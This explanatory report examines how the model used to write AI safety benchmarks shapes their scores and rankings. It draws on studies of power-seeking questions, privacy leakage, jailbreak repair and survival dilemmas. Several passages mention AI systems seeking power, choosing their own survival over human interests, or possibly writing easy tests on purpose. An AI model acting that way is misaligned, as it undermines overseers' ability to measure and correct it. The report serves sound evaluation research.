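# How the choice of generator model affects AI safety benchmarks

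## How language models write safety benchmarks

An AI safety benchmark is a standard test of how readily an AI system does something harmful, such as writing hate speech, helping with a crime or leaking private data. It pairs a set of prompts with a scoring rule, so anyone can give several systems the same prompts and compare the results. Most of the systems tested are large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A single test item is called a probe, and the model that answers it is called the target.

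The answers to a safety test are usually open to dispute, whereas those to a mathematics test are rarely disputed. Harm is a judgement, and specialists disagree about it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They point out that GPT-5 beats the much older GPT-2 on knowledge and coherence, yet may count as the worse model because it can help design a weapon and GPT-2 cannot. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One of them, a mental health researcher, reported that even clinical psychiatrists struggle to identify harm within their own field.

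A benchmark may need thousands of probes, and writing them by hand is slow, so many builders now use a language model, called the generator, to write them. A result attributed to the target may therefore depend partly on the generator, and a different generator might have led to a different result.

### How common model-written probes are

About 45% of the safety benchmarks in SafetyPrompts, an online catalogue of open safety datasets, contain model-written items, according to a 2024 estimate. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), the review behind the catalogue, found that LLMs wrote 21 (20.6%) of the 102 datasets released between the start of 2023 and mid-December 2024 entirely, most often using some version of GPT-3.5. The two figures probably differ mostly because the 45% also includes datasets that a model wrote only in part. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns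 and colleagues, 2025), which covers benchmarks of every kind, found LLM-generated items in 31.2% of 445 conference papers from 2018 to 2024.

Newer counts are scarce. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks and includes a field for how each was created, but its headline totals cover language, upkeep and complexity, so this report still relies on the 2024 figures. Those figures may well understate the current share of model-written benchmarks. They may also miss some earlier model-written content, because benchmark builders often reuse existing items. Röttger's team found that 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their items from older datasets. A benchmark can therefore contain model-written items even if its builders never used a generator.

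### One probe from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to test for power-seeking, the tendency of an AI system to acquire more access or control than its task requires. The team gives the generator a definition of the behaviour and a few example items that show the format and tone, then instructs it to write forty more. One of these might describe an assistant that is tidying a company's calendar and finds the administrator's password in a shared note. The item asks whether the assistant would (A) log in as administrator and finish sooner or (B) ask for the access it needs. The generator also writes the answer key, which marks A as the answer that matches the behaviour.

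The team then filters out duplicates and unclear or off-topic items. It may also test the candidates on a few models, called a steering panel, and drop those that every model answers the same way, because such items don't help distinguish one target from another. If the calendar probe passes the filter, the target picks a letter, and a short script compares it with the key. The target's score is the share of probes on which it gave the safe answer.

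Many safety benchmarks use open-ended requests, such as a request for a phishing email, instead of multiple-choice questions. The target model can reply at any length, and another language model, the judge, labels the reply safe or unsafe. The judge's instructions replace the answer key, and a language model can write those too. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), an LLM wrote the 3,489 prompts, and an LLM also wrote a separate marking scheme for each one.

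### Several models behind one name

In a paper, "the generator" can mean the model that wrote the questions or a group of models that built the benchmark together. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), a system that writes new safety, security and privacy tests on demand, assigns most jobs to separate models. One LLM proposes subtopics and writes the items. A panel of three small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and rerun) guides the generation. A larger group of open-weight models then measures how hard each candidate item is and how well it distinguishes between models. The models ultimately tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, take no part in construction. The correct answers come from outside sources, and for factual questions the generator must draw them from a Wikipedia passage.

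*SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) has no single generator model. Its seven software agents, driven by DeepSeek-V3, produced 23,446 prompts in four days. An "uncensored" model, Dolphin 3.0, wrote harmful text, a random set of LLMs tried out the prompts, and a separate model, GuardReasoner, judged the replies of the models being tested. LLMs had generated 30.9% of the raw material, while 47.6% came from existing benchmarks and the rest from websites. DeepSeek-V3 was also one of the twenty models tested, and ranked tenth. This overlap matters if models do better on tests that they or closely related models helped to write.

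Zhu's team ran two of the agents on seven models and measured how often each model completed the task. The models succeeded in 70% to 90% of attempts at removing duplicates and 60% to 70% of attempts at filtering. These rates are useful to someone who wants to run the pipeline, but they don't show whether a different model would have changed the targets' scores.

### How a generator can change the results

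The generator model can affect a benchmark's results through its choice of topics. A definition of "harm" or "power-seeking" covers a wide range of situations, and the generator picks a few hundred of them. When Zhu's team prompted LLMs to list all the dimensions of safety, the lists changed from one attempt to the next and left areas uncovered, so the team merged the categories of existing benchmarks instead. A tested model that handles money safely but is careless with passwords will score well or badly depending on which subject the generator covered more often.

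Wording matters more in safety tests than in most others. Rephrasing an arithmetic problem doesn't change its answer, but a model's decision to refuse depends on how it reads the request. The privacy test in SSP-Bench shows how large this effect can be. Deniz and his co-authors planted invented personal details in legal and medical documents and tried to extract them with six kinds of request. GPT-5 leaked the details in 0.0% of cases when the request looked like a database query, and in 93.4% when it asked for a paraphrase of the document. The researchers had fixed the six framings in advance, so a generator model did not cause this difference. But a generator that mostly produced one framing could give GPT-5 a leak rate anywhere from near 0% to about 90%, depending on the framing.

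Probes also need to be suitably difficult, because a probe that every target passes or every target fails adds nothing to the ranking. Deniz and colleagues measure this with p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that pass. This value peaks at 0.25 when half of them pass and falls to zero when all pass or all fail. A generator that writes only blunt requests for bomb recipes will yield a benchmark on which recent models all score very well. Filtering can partly fix this. In the finished SafetyFlow benchmark, the safest and least safe targets are about 33 points apart, but the gap shrank to 12.68 points when Zhu and colleagues left out the filtering step.

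Random errors in the answer key move all the scores towards 50% but preserve the ranking of targets, as long as fewer than half the keys are wrong. If a fraction e of the keys is wrong and a target picks the power-seeking option on a fraction p of the probes, its measured rate is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. With 10% of keys wrong, a target with a true rate of 20% is measured at 26%, and one with a true rate of 80% is measured at 74%. Clustered errors are worse because they can change the ranking. For example, if the generator consistently mislabels probes about passwords, its errors penalise the targets that handle passwords well.

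Finally, the generator may refuse to write harmful material or may tone it down. Developers train most commercial chat models to decline harmful requests, and a safety benchmark consists largely of such requests. Toned-down probes are harder to spot than outright refusals, and they make every target look safer than it is. An uncensored model like the one in SafetyFlow is appealing for this reason, although it may well write less well than the best commercial systems.

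### Scores, rankings and findings

"The results changed" can mean three things. A target's absolute score is its number, say 76% safe answers. The ranking is the order in which the targets finish. The qualitative finding is the sentence that people take away, for example that larger models in some family are less safe than smaller ones. These can come apart. Google's Gemma-3 models scored lower on safety as they grew, both on older fixed tests and on the new probes from SSP-Bench, but the drop from the 1-billion-parameter model to the 27-billion one was 1.1 points on the former and 8.3 on the latter. The direction is the same, though few readers would have noticed it in the first set of numbers. (The two sets of tests differ in far more than their generator, so this says little about generators as such.)

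Two invented cases show how the comparison works. In both cases, generator models X and Y each write a benchmark for the same behaviour, and four target models are tested on both benchmarks. Each figure is the share of a target model's answers that are safe.

| Target | Case 1, X | Case 1, Y | Case 2, X | Case 2, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 78% | 90% | 78% |
| B | 80% | 66% | 76% | 61% |
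| C | 70% | 55% | 74% | 63% |
| D | 60% | 41% | 60% | 41% |

In case 1, every score falls by 12 to 19 points, and the order stays A, B, C, D. Switching generators therefore changes whether target B clears a 75% safety bar, but not which target ranks as safest. In case 2, B and C are two points apart and swap places.

Spearman's rho measures the agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 (one order is the reverse of the other) to 1 (the orders are identical). It equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a target's two ranks and n is the number of targets. In case 1, every d is zero, so rho is 1. In case 2, B and C each move by one place, so Σd² is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

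Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of targets that both benchmarks put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four targets make six pairs, so case 1 gives 6/6 = 1 and case 2 gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tau is easy to interpret because (1 + tau)/2 is the share of pairs that keep their order, ties aside. Neither rho nor tau means much with so few targets. Four of the 24 ways to order four targets give a rho of at least 0.8 against any fixed order, so a random ranking would do at least as well as case 2 one time in six.

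The generator probably did not cause the swap in case 2, or at least the scores are not precise enough to show that it did. Every score comes from a limited sample of probes, and a confidence interval expresses how far the score might be off for that reason alone. A 95% interval is a range around the measured value, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeats of the measurement. If the benchmark from generator X has 200 probes, the interval is roughly 70% to 82% for B's score of 76%, and 68% to 80% for C's score of 74%. Another 200 probes from the *same* generator could easily reverse their order. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, it takes about 3,600 probes to distinguish a two-point gap from chance.

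Correlations also need intervals. When Deniz's group compared their new safety ranking with that of an existing leaderboard, tau was −0.016, with a 95% interval from −0.394 to 0.360. This shows no clear relation, though a moderate one in either direction remains possible. The leaderboard averaged tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with tests of whether its output contains harmful language. With the refusal tests alone, tau rose to 0.670, with an interval from 0.478 to 0.841, well above zero. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmark papers they reviewed, and Yu and colleagues report that safety benchmarks typically give a single figure without an interval.

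The effect of changing the generator is best judged against the variation between runs with the same generator. The SSP-Bench team ran their whole pipeline three times for safety and three times for hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), changing only the random seeds. On average, 96.6% of model pairs kept their order between runs on safety, and 86.8% on hallucination. A new generator that reorders 13% of pairs on a hallucination test therefore changes the ranking no more than a rerun would. The team also rebuilt the safety benchmark with a different steering panel, replacing the three small open-weight models with small commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The new panel was much stricter, refusing 76.8% of the prompts on average, compared with 58.6% for the old one. Tau between the two resulting rankings was 0.928, which means that about 96.4% of pairs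 kept their order, practically the same as for a rerun.

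## Model-written tests compared with human-written ones

One way to check a model-written benchmark is to have people write questions for the same definition and compare a target model's scores on the two sets. The best-known pair comes from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic. The models involved are long out of date, but researchers still use the questions.

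### One definition, two sets of questions

The relevant part of that project, Advanced AI Risk, contains about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories. Some categories cover a desire for power, wealth or survival. Others cover willingness to accept new goals, cooperation with other AI systems, or awareness of being an AI. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and an early in-house version of Claude wrote the rest.

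The generator worked from a prompt that defined the behaviour, explained why it might be dangerous and gave a few examples written by the researchers. Each call produced one question with two possible answers. The team set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to 1.4 instead of the usual 1.0, presumably for variety. The answer key came from a separate call that labelled which answer matched the behaviour. *CRiskEval* (2024), a Chinese risk benchmark with items corrected by human annotators, notes that Perez's team also used a model to judge whether the questions were relevant. Crowd workers then checked a sample. Across the whole project, they rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the recorded answers.

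Both sets follow the same 16 definitions, so a power-seeking target model should appear about equally power-seeking on both. If it doesn't, at least one set is also measuring something else.

Faults in these questions can still affect new research. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses model-written datasets from the same project to study traits such as narcissism and risk-seeking. *DISCO* (2025), which tests a way of steering models through their internal activity, took its power-seeking and wealth-seeking questions from the model-written sets. It switched to the human-written questions for corrigibility (a model's willingness to let people change its goals) because the researchers found the model-written ones noisy and unstructured.

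### Scores on the two sets

In 2024 a group of researchers gave both sets of questions to GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, two inexpensive commercial models of the time. Averaged over the categories, the share of answers that matched the behaviour being tested differed between the sets by 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Haiku. The widest gap was in power-seeking, where Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

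The group ran each test four times and compared the averages with Welch's t-test, which checks whether two means differ by more than run-to-run variation would explain. It reports significant differences in 14 of the 16 categories (15, according to its appendix). Rerunning the same questions measures the randomness in a target's answers, but not the chance variation in which questions the writers thought of. With about 500 human-written and 1,000 model-written questions per category, that variation amounts to about 5 points either way, too little to explain average gaps of 14 and 23 points.

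The 63-point gap may result from an error in the answer key. The same researchers found, among other faults in the model-written questions, that the key was completely inverted in two categories, power-seeking and wealth-seeking. With an inverted key, a target that accepts power on 12% of the questions scores 88%. The researchers don't make clear whether they corrected the key before calculating Haiku's score. If they didn't, the gap is really 13 points, and the human-written questions make Haiku look more power-seeking than the model-written ones do. The inversion looks like a mistake in preparing the files, since a generator that misunderstood the task would still have got some keys right. If that mistake came after crowd workers reviewed the labels, it would also explain how they could approve nearly all of them.

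But inverted keys can't account for the whole gap. Even if wealth-seeking had a gap as wide as power-seeking's and the right key removed it entirely, Haiku's average gap would still be about 16 points. The researchers also found a gap of more than 40 points on a model's willingness to coordinate with other versions of itself, a category for which they report no inversion.

Format may explain some of the rest. The human-written questions have uniform headings and end with "Answer:", which prompts the target to reply with a letter. The model-written questions have varied headings and never end that way. They also have exactly two options, while some human-written questions have as many as eight. A target guessing at random would therefore probably match the behaviour more often on the model-written set.

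Some of the model-written test items gave the answer away with notes such as "(PICK THIS)" next to an option. Others contained no question or appeared more than ten times. The researchers think the generator left the answer hints because it was repeating patterns from its training data, but they worry that a future model might write easy tests on purpose.

### Telling the sets apart

To compare the questions themselves, the 2024 group turned each one into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and trained a classifier to separate the model-written questions from the human-written ones with a straight line. The classifier put 99% of the questions on the correct side. Given samples from each side, a language model listed formality, readability and topic as possible differences.

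The researchers had trouble telling the sets apart by eye and say they aren't confident in this measure. The classifier may have relied on the differences in layout, in which case we would learn little from it about what the questions test.

Another check, the limit test, measures whether a set of questions can draw out both kinds of answer. The group gave GPT-4o mini the definition of a behaviour, such as power-seeking, and told it to answer once in the way that showed the behaviour most and once in the way that showed it least. If the questions are sound, the measured rate of the behaviour should be near 100% in the first case and near 0% in the second. A small difference suggests that the questions are confusing, wrongly keyed or so blunt that the model refuses to answer. An inverted key should be easy to spot because the rate would be higher when the model was told to show the behaviour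 least.

The result also depends on the instruction. When the researchers used a program to search for better prompts, the limit rose by as much as 35 points on some sets without any change to the questions. The test suits inclinations better than abilities. For example, telling a model to be as self-aware as possible doesn't enable it to answer questions about its own architecture correctly if it doesn't know what that architecture is.

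GPT-4o mini also graded every question from 1 to 10. The model-written questions averaged 8.1, the Anthropic researchers' own examples 7.5 and the human-written questions 7.2. The marking scheme partly explains this order. A flawless question that asks the target directly about its preferences gets a 7, and only questions that put the target in a realistic situation get 8 or above. A human-written set with few errors could therefore average 7.2 because its writers asked about preferences directly.

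It's also doubtful that the judge noticed every error. The scheme gives a 3 to a question with a wrong answer key. If the judge had given that score to two whole categories, the other fourteen would have needed to average about 8.8 to bring the overall mean to 8.1. Even the group's own new questions only reached 8.5, after the group had discarded everything below 7. Either the group had already fixed the keys or the judge missed most of the errors. Models may also judge quality differently from experts. In *AutoCode* (2025), which had language models set problems for programming contests, experts' and models' judgements of quality showed almost no correlation, although the models largely agreed with one another.

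### What closed the gap

The 2024 group then generated new questions with a much newer model, and the gap between human-written and model-written questions fell to 2 or 3 points. They suggest the old generator may have caused the original gap.

But the gap only closed this far after they had also extracted the topics of the human-written questions and told the new generator to write about them. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that sorts thousands of words into a few groups that tend to occur together. For power-seeking, the resulting topics included the US presidency, the appeal of power and the supervision of others. Two things therefore changed at once:

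| Average gap to the human-written questions | Without their topics | With their topics |
|---|---|---|
| Old generator | 14 points (GPT-3.5), 23 points (Haiku) | no result |
| New generator | wider than 2–3 points, no figure given | 2–3 points |

A figure for either missing cell would show how much of the improvement came from the generator. Without one, the new generator might have closed most of the gap by itself or hardly any of it.

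The procedure changed in other ways too. The new generator wrote questions in batches of up to forty, supplied the answer key in the same step and returned everything in a fixed format. A correct key and a uniform layout could have narrowed the gap whichever competent generator was used.

The group's final released questions leave out the borrowed topics, so the figure of 2 or 3 points doesn't apply to them. In limit tests, these questions had a wider swing than the originals in most categories. They did badly on self-awareness, where the wrong answer often involves claiming a human experience, such as a love of spicy food. Models did not make such claims even when told to.

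The group also proposed two measures of variety. Normalized Volume Ratio compares the volume of the smallest box that holds all the embeddings with that of a fixed cube, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. Embedding Diversity Entropy measures how evenly the questions spread in different directions. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, d is the number of directions and pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log d. It is 1 for an even spread and 0 if all the variation lies along one line. On average, the new questions scored 2.9% higher than the originals on the box measure and 1% lower on entropy, so a better generator didn't clearly produce more varied questions.

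Most of the entropy values were around 0.65, which is high for sets of this size. The new sets have about 180 questions per category, and 180 points can vary in at most 179 directions. If the group used the same 1,024-number embeddings as before, the maximum is log 179 / log 1,024, or about 0.75.

### Human questions as a yardstick

Two sets with a small gap between them could both be wrong, and a large gap doesn't show which set is at fault. The 2024 group found problems in the human-written questions too, and decided not to treat them as the standard to copy, partly because human writers can miss topics just as a generator can.

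Human authors also make plain mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) manually checked 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used exam for language models that students compiled from online sources. It found questions that lacked necessary context, and others where the source gave the answer as B but MMLU recorded C.

### High ratings and different results

Builders often ask people to rate model-written items instead of comparing results on model-written and human-written tests. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, did this on a large scale for BigToM, a benchmark of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. In one story, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague replaces the oat milk with almond milk. If Noor doesn't see the swap,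 she still believes the pitcher holds oat milk. The researchers designed a template for such stories, and GPT-4 filled it in 200 times, writing one sentence per slot. Different combinations of those sentences gave 25 items per story, or 5,000 in all.

The researchers had 200 participants rate a sample of BigToM items alongside crowd-sourced and expert-written ones. The BigToM items scored 1.15 points higher than the crowd-sourced items (95% interval 1.07 to 1.24) and 0.26 points higher than the expert-written ones (0.18 to 0.35).

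These figures average three ratings: whether the story was easy to understand, whether the question and answers made sense, and whether the correct answer was unambiguous. All three measure clarity, but a clear question can still be too easy or cover only part of the behaviour. GPT-4 came close to human performance on much of BigToM but did poorly on another theory-of-mind test, which adapts existing stories with twists such as transparent containers. Gandhi's team argues that GPT-4 did poorly on that test because its stories don't state what the characters can see. Even if that's right, the two tests would give a reader different impressions of GPT-4.

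People also designed the structure of every BigToM story, so the ratings are weaker evidence of what a generator can do unaided. Even within the template, GPT-3.5 and an older OpenAI model made too many mistakes, and extra rounds of checking and revision didn't fix them. A later check with Claude 2 as the generator went better. On Claude 2's 30 stories (750 items), GPT-4 scored 85.8%, compared with 86.1% on the stories it had written itself. Claude 2 scored 67.5% on its own stories and 70.8% on GPT-4's. Both models scored similarly on the two sets and their ranking didn't change, but a ranking of only two models is a limited test.

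Ratings are still a common form of validation in 2026. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a test of how models behave under pressure, 100 participants rated scenarios for qualities such as plausibility and clarity. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, two annotators checked 160 generated scenarios and agreed on whether to pass or fail 147 of them. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes a stronger case for model-written items by arguing that each set targets a single propensity by construction. The instructions do target a single propensity, but the 2022 questions also came from single-behaviour definitions, and the human-written and model-written versions still gave different results.

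### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Model-written tests can be rated highly and still give different results from human-written ones. The clearest recent evidence comes from reading comprehension. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two human-written tests, CondaQA (on negation) and DROP (on quantities). An early prompt produced valid CondaQA questions only 37.5% of the time, and the final version, with several automatic filters, reached 72.8%.

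Sixteen language-technology researchers then judged both versions. They considered 64.5% of the model-written CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the originals, and for DROP the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. The authors put this down to the simplicity of the model's work, which kept more strictly to the guidelines. But the targets found the model-written versions easier:

| Target | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, model | DROP, human | DROP, model |
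|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |

(CondaQA scores are percentages of correct answers. DROP scores measure the overlap between the given and the correct answer.)

On DROP, scores rose by 17 to 24 points and the ranking stayed the same. On CondaQA, scores rose less, but GPT-4o moved from last place to first, and Spearman's rho between the two rankings is −0.3. With only five targets, several of which have similar scores, that isn't firm evidence of a reversal. A stricter way of scoring CondaQA gives a target credit only if it answers a question correctly for all four versions of a passage. Under this scoring, Llama fell from first place (51.2%) to last (36.4%), but the percentages are consistent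 with samples of only 43 and 44 such groups, so chance could have produced the drop.

The rise in scores is harder to dismiss, at least on DROP. Gill and colleagues kept only model-written questions that one of them judged valid and that at least two of three annotators answered the same way. This filter may have removed some hard questions along with the ambiguous ones.

Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, got a more encouraging result. They had models write questions about passages from 12 existing question-answering datasets, then compared the tested models' scores on these questions with their scores on the datasets' human-written questions. With questions pooled from several generators, the rank correlation was 0.91. The correlation between the scores themselves was 0.74. The tested models varied widely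 in size, and a ranking is easier to reproduce when the models' scores are far apart. A language model had also reworded most of the human-written questions so that they made sense without the passage, which may have made the two sets of questions more alike.

Model-written and human-written tests can rank systems differently when the systems perform similarly. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared five language models inside systems that look up documents before they answer. The two kinds of test often ranked the five models differently, and for some datasets and scoring methods the rankings were negatively correlated (Kendall's tau was below zero).

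All three studies use questions whose correct answers are in a document. A test of power-seeking has no such source of correct answers, so its generator can more easily stray from the definition. Good agreement on factual questions may therefore not extend to tests of power-seeking.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audits how often models refuse harmless requests. It includes prompts from XSTest, which people wrote by hand, and from OR-Bench, which a language model generated. Several models refused a much larger share of the harmless prompts in XSTest than in OR-Bench. The audit attributes this to alarming words in innocent questions, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a Python process. XSTest's creators chose such words deliberately, so the difference may come from what each benchmark was designed to test rather than from whether a person or a model wrote the prompts.

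## Safety benchmarks rebuilt with a second generator

A regeneration test measures a generator's effect directly. A second model rebuilds all or part of a benchmark, and researchers test the same target models on both versions. The generator should be the only difference between the versions, but the 2024 study of power-seeking questions also changed the topics and layout.

### What has to stay the same

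The second generator should receive the same instructions, examples and source material as the first. The filters, number of items, targets and their settings, and judge should also stay the same. For example, *RankJudge* (2026), which benchmarks judge models rather than safety, replaced gpt-5.5 with opus-4.7 as the generator and kept the same source documents, instructions, quality checks and panel of 21 judges under test.

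Pipelines often use one model to write the items, repair the rejected ones and decide which to keep. If the second generator does all three, a change in scores could come from its writing or its filtering. Deniz and colleagues replaced only the steering panel when they rebuilt SSP-Bench, so their result doesn't show how the choice of generator affects scores.

Using the same instructions for both generators can also favour the first, because benchmark builders tend to adjust their instructions until the first generator's output looks right.

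### Four rebuilt benchmarks

At least four teams published a regeneration test of a safety benchmark in 2026. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) tests whether models change their answer when new facts make the usual safe choice harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) covers harmful requests that a model must piece together from a long text. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) covers interdependent privacy, which is at stake when one person's data also reveals something about other people, as a group photo does. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of repairing a model after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to provide help it should refuse.

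| Study | First and second generator | Second version | Targets | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and Kwon | Gemini-3-Flash; gpt-5.4-mini | 51 scenarios | 4 models | How often a target keeps an answer that has become harmful | Claude highest on both versions; the other three change order |
| Fu and colleagues | gemini-2.0-flash-lite; Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct | 100 requests, each split in three ways | 1 model | Share of replies that don't fulfil the harmful request | Mean difference of 3.4 points; same downward trend |
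| Hussain and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct; Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 scenarios (97 in the first version) | 8 models | Accuracy on nine questions per scenario | Averages of 74.8% and 73.4%; the top four change order |
| Canesse and colleagues | Mistral Large; GPT-4o | 29 prompts around each of 200 jailbreaks | 4 repair methods on 4 models | Harmful prompts refused; harmless prompts answered | Same order on average; best method at blocking harm changes on three models |

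In all four studies the generator worked from existing material, adding a twist to a published dilemma, splitting up a published request, expanding a short privacy case or writing variations on a known jailbreak. That material largely fixed the topics, so the studies are better evidence of how the generator affects wording and difficulty than of how it affects the choice of topics.

None of the four comparisons includes a rerun with the first generator, so sampling error is the only yardstick for their differences.

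### Claude stays the most brittle

Choi and Kwon started from PacifAIst, an existing set of multiple-choice dilemmas that pit an AI system's survival, resources or goals against human interests. A generator added an update of a few sentences that made the original safe answer harmful and a different answer correct. For example, waiting may be the safe response to odd activity on a file server, but not once it's clear that a process is encrypting the files. The brittle safety rate is the share of scenarios in which the target keeps its original answer after the update, counting only those it got right before the update.

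For the regeneration test, the researchers drew 51 of the 351 scenarios, 17 from each of three categories, and had gpt-5.4-mini write new updates. The original scenarios, the instructions, the sampling temperature and the validation rules stayed the same. They report percentages, but these convert back into counts, because the targets had answered 44 or 45 of the 51 original scenarios correctly:

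| Target | Updates by Gemini-3-Flash | Updates by gpt-5.4-mini | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 of 44 (52.3%) | 22 of 44 (50.0%) | −1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 of 44 (22.7%) | 11 of 44 (25.0%) | +1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 8 of 45 (17.8%) | 11 of 45 (24.4%) | +3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 of 45 (15.6%) | 12 of 45 (26.7%) | +5 |

Claude is the most brittle of the four models on both versions, by at least 23 points. It is also the most brittle of the four on the full benchmark, at 43.8%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 22.8%. This is good evidence that Gemini-3-Flash's writing did not cause Claude's unusual result.

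Only Claude kept its rank among the four targets with the second generator, although Choi and Kwon write that the relative order stayed the same. Gemini went from the least brittle to the second most brittle, and Spearman's rho between the two orders is 0.4.

Their main finding is that all 12 models they studied are more brittle on safety dilemmas than on everyday common-sense questions, by 17.4 points on average. The regeneration test doesn't cover this comparison, because they regenerated only the safety updates and not the common-sense ones. For Qwen3-32B the gap is 0.8 points, so a small change in either set of updates could reverse it.

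The instructions for the two sets also differed. The common-sense instructions required updates that support exactly one answer. Choi and Kwon argue that this should have made models more brittle on common sense, so the difference in instructions can't explain the gap. Their reasoning seems backwards, since a clearer update should make it easier for a model to drop the old answer.

### Could Gemini's change be chance?

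Gemini's rate rose by 11.1 points, or five of 45 scenarios. If the two versions were equally hard for Gemini, the best estimate of its true rate would be 19 of 90, or about 21%. The difference between two independent samples of 45 would then have a standard deviation of about 3.9 scenarios, and a difference of five or more would occur 20% to 30% of the time, depending on the statistical test. With four targets in the comparison, at least one would probably move this far by chance.

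The usual formula for the number of scenarios needed in each of two independent groups is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates, 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 15.6% and 26.7%, n is about 208 per version, more than four times the 45 that Choi and Kwon had. Regenerating the whole benchmark would have been enough, because Gemini answered about 300 of the 351 original scenarios correctly. Detecting a true difference half as large would take about 760 per version.

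However, the two versions share the same scenarios, so they are not independent groups. Some dilemmas are hard no matter which model writes the update. A paired comparison removes this source of noise by using only the scenarios where Gemini was brittle on one version but not the other.

The totals give only a range for how many scenarios had a brittle answer on just one version, but the difference between versions misses the usual 5% significance threshold anywhere in that range. If all seven scenarios with brittle answers on the first version also had them on the second, then five were brittle only on the second and none only on the first. A fair coin would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, 6.25% of the time. If none of the brittle answers overlapped, the split is 12 to 7, and a coin would produce one at least that uneven 36% of the time.

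In a larger study, pairing could greatly reduce the number of scenarios that need scoring. About 70 would be enough if the changes were as one-sided as 5 to 0, and about 125 if they were closer to 7 to 2. If the brittle answers overlapped no more than chance would predict, pairing wouldn't help and the study would still need about 210.

### A possible family advantage

Choi and Kwon suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro may have handled the updates better because a related model, Gemini-3-Flash, wrote them. If so, the main benchmark slightly understates its brittleness. This is consistent with Gemini 3.1 Pro having the largest increase in measured brittleness when a model from another company wrote the updates.

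The other targets fit less well. GPT-5.4 should have become less brittle on updates from gpt-5.4-mini, but it had one more brittle answer. Choi and Kwon list it among the targets whose rates rose with a generator from another family, but gpt-5.4-mini is its close relative. Grok, which is related to neither generator, had three more brittle answers, and Gemini's increase was only two scenarios larger. Perhaps gpt-5.4-mini wrote updates that were slightly harder for most targets.

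*RankJudge* reports a clearer pattern on a different task. Only the model that had written the items benefited from the choice of generator, which barely affected the ranking of the other judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on both versions, although it had written neither. A study that used two generators and included a relative of each among the target models could also test whether safety benchmarks favor the generator's family, but it would need far more than 51 scenarios.

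### The same trend with one target

The benchmark by Fu and colleagues starts from 100 harmful requests. The generator splits each request into pieces, none of which states the whole request, and the researchers scatter the pieces through a long, unrelated text. They then ask the target, in neutral terms, to put the information together. The benchmark uses three text lengths and three ways of splitting a request, each requiring more complex reasoning than the last.

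The researchers had Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct split all 100 requests again and tested one target, GPT-oss-20b, on both versions. With no surrounding text, the target avoided fulfilling the request in 89.0% of cases on the original version and 85.7% on the new one. With the most surrounding text, about 64,000 tokens (pieces of words), the rates were 48.0% and 51.0%. Across the nine combinations of splitting method and length, the two versions differed by 3.4 percentage points on average.

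The 3.4-point difference is no larger than chance would produce. Two independent sets of 100 requests would differ by about 5 points on average, even with the same generator. The two versions share requests, which should make the expected difference somewhat smaller. The most complex way of splitting a request gave the lowest safety score at every length on both versions.

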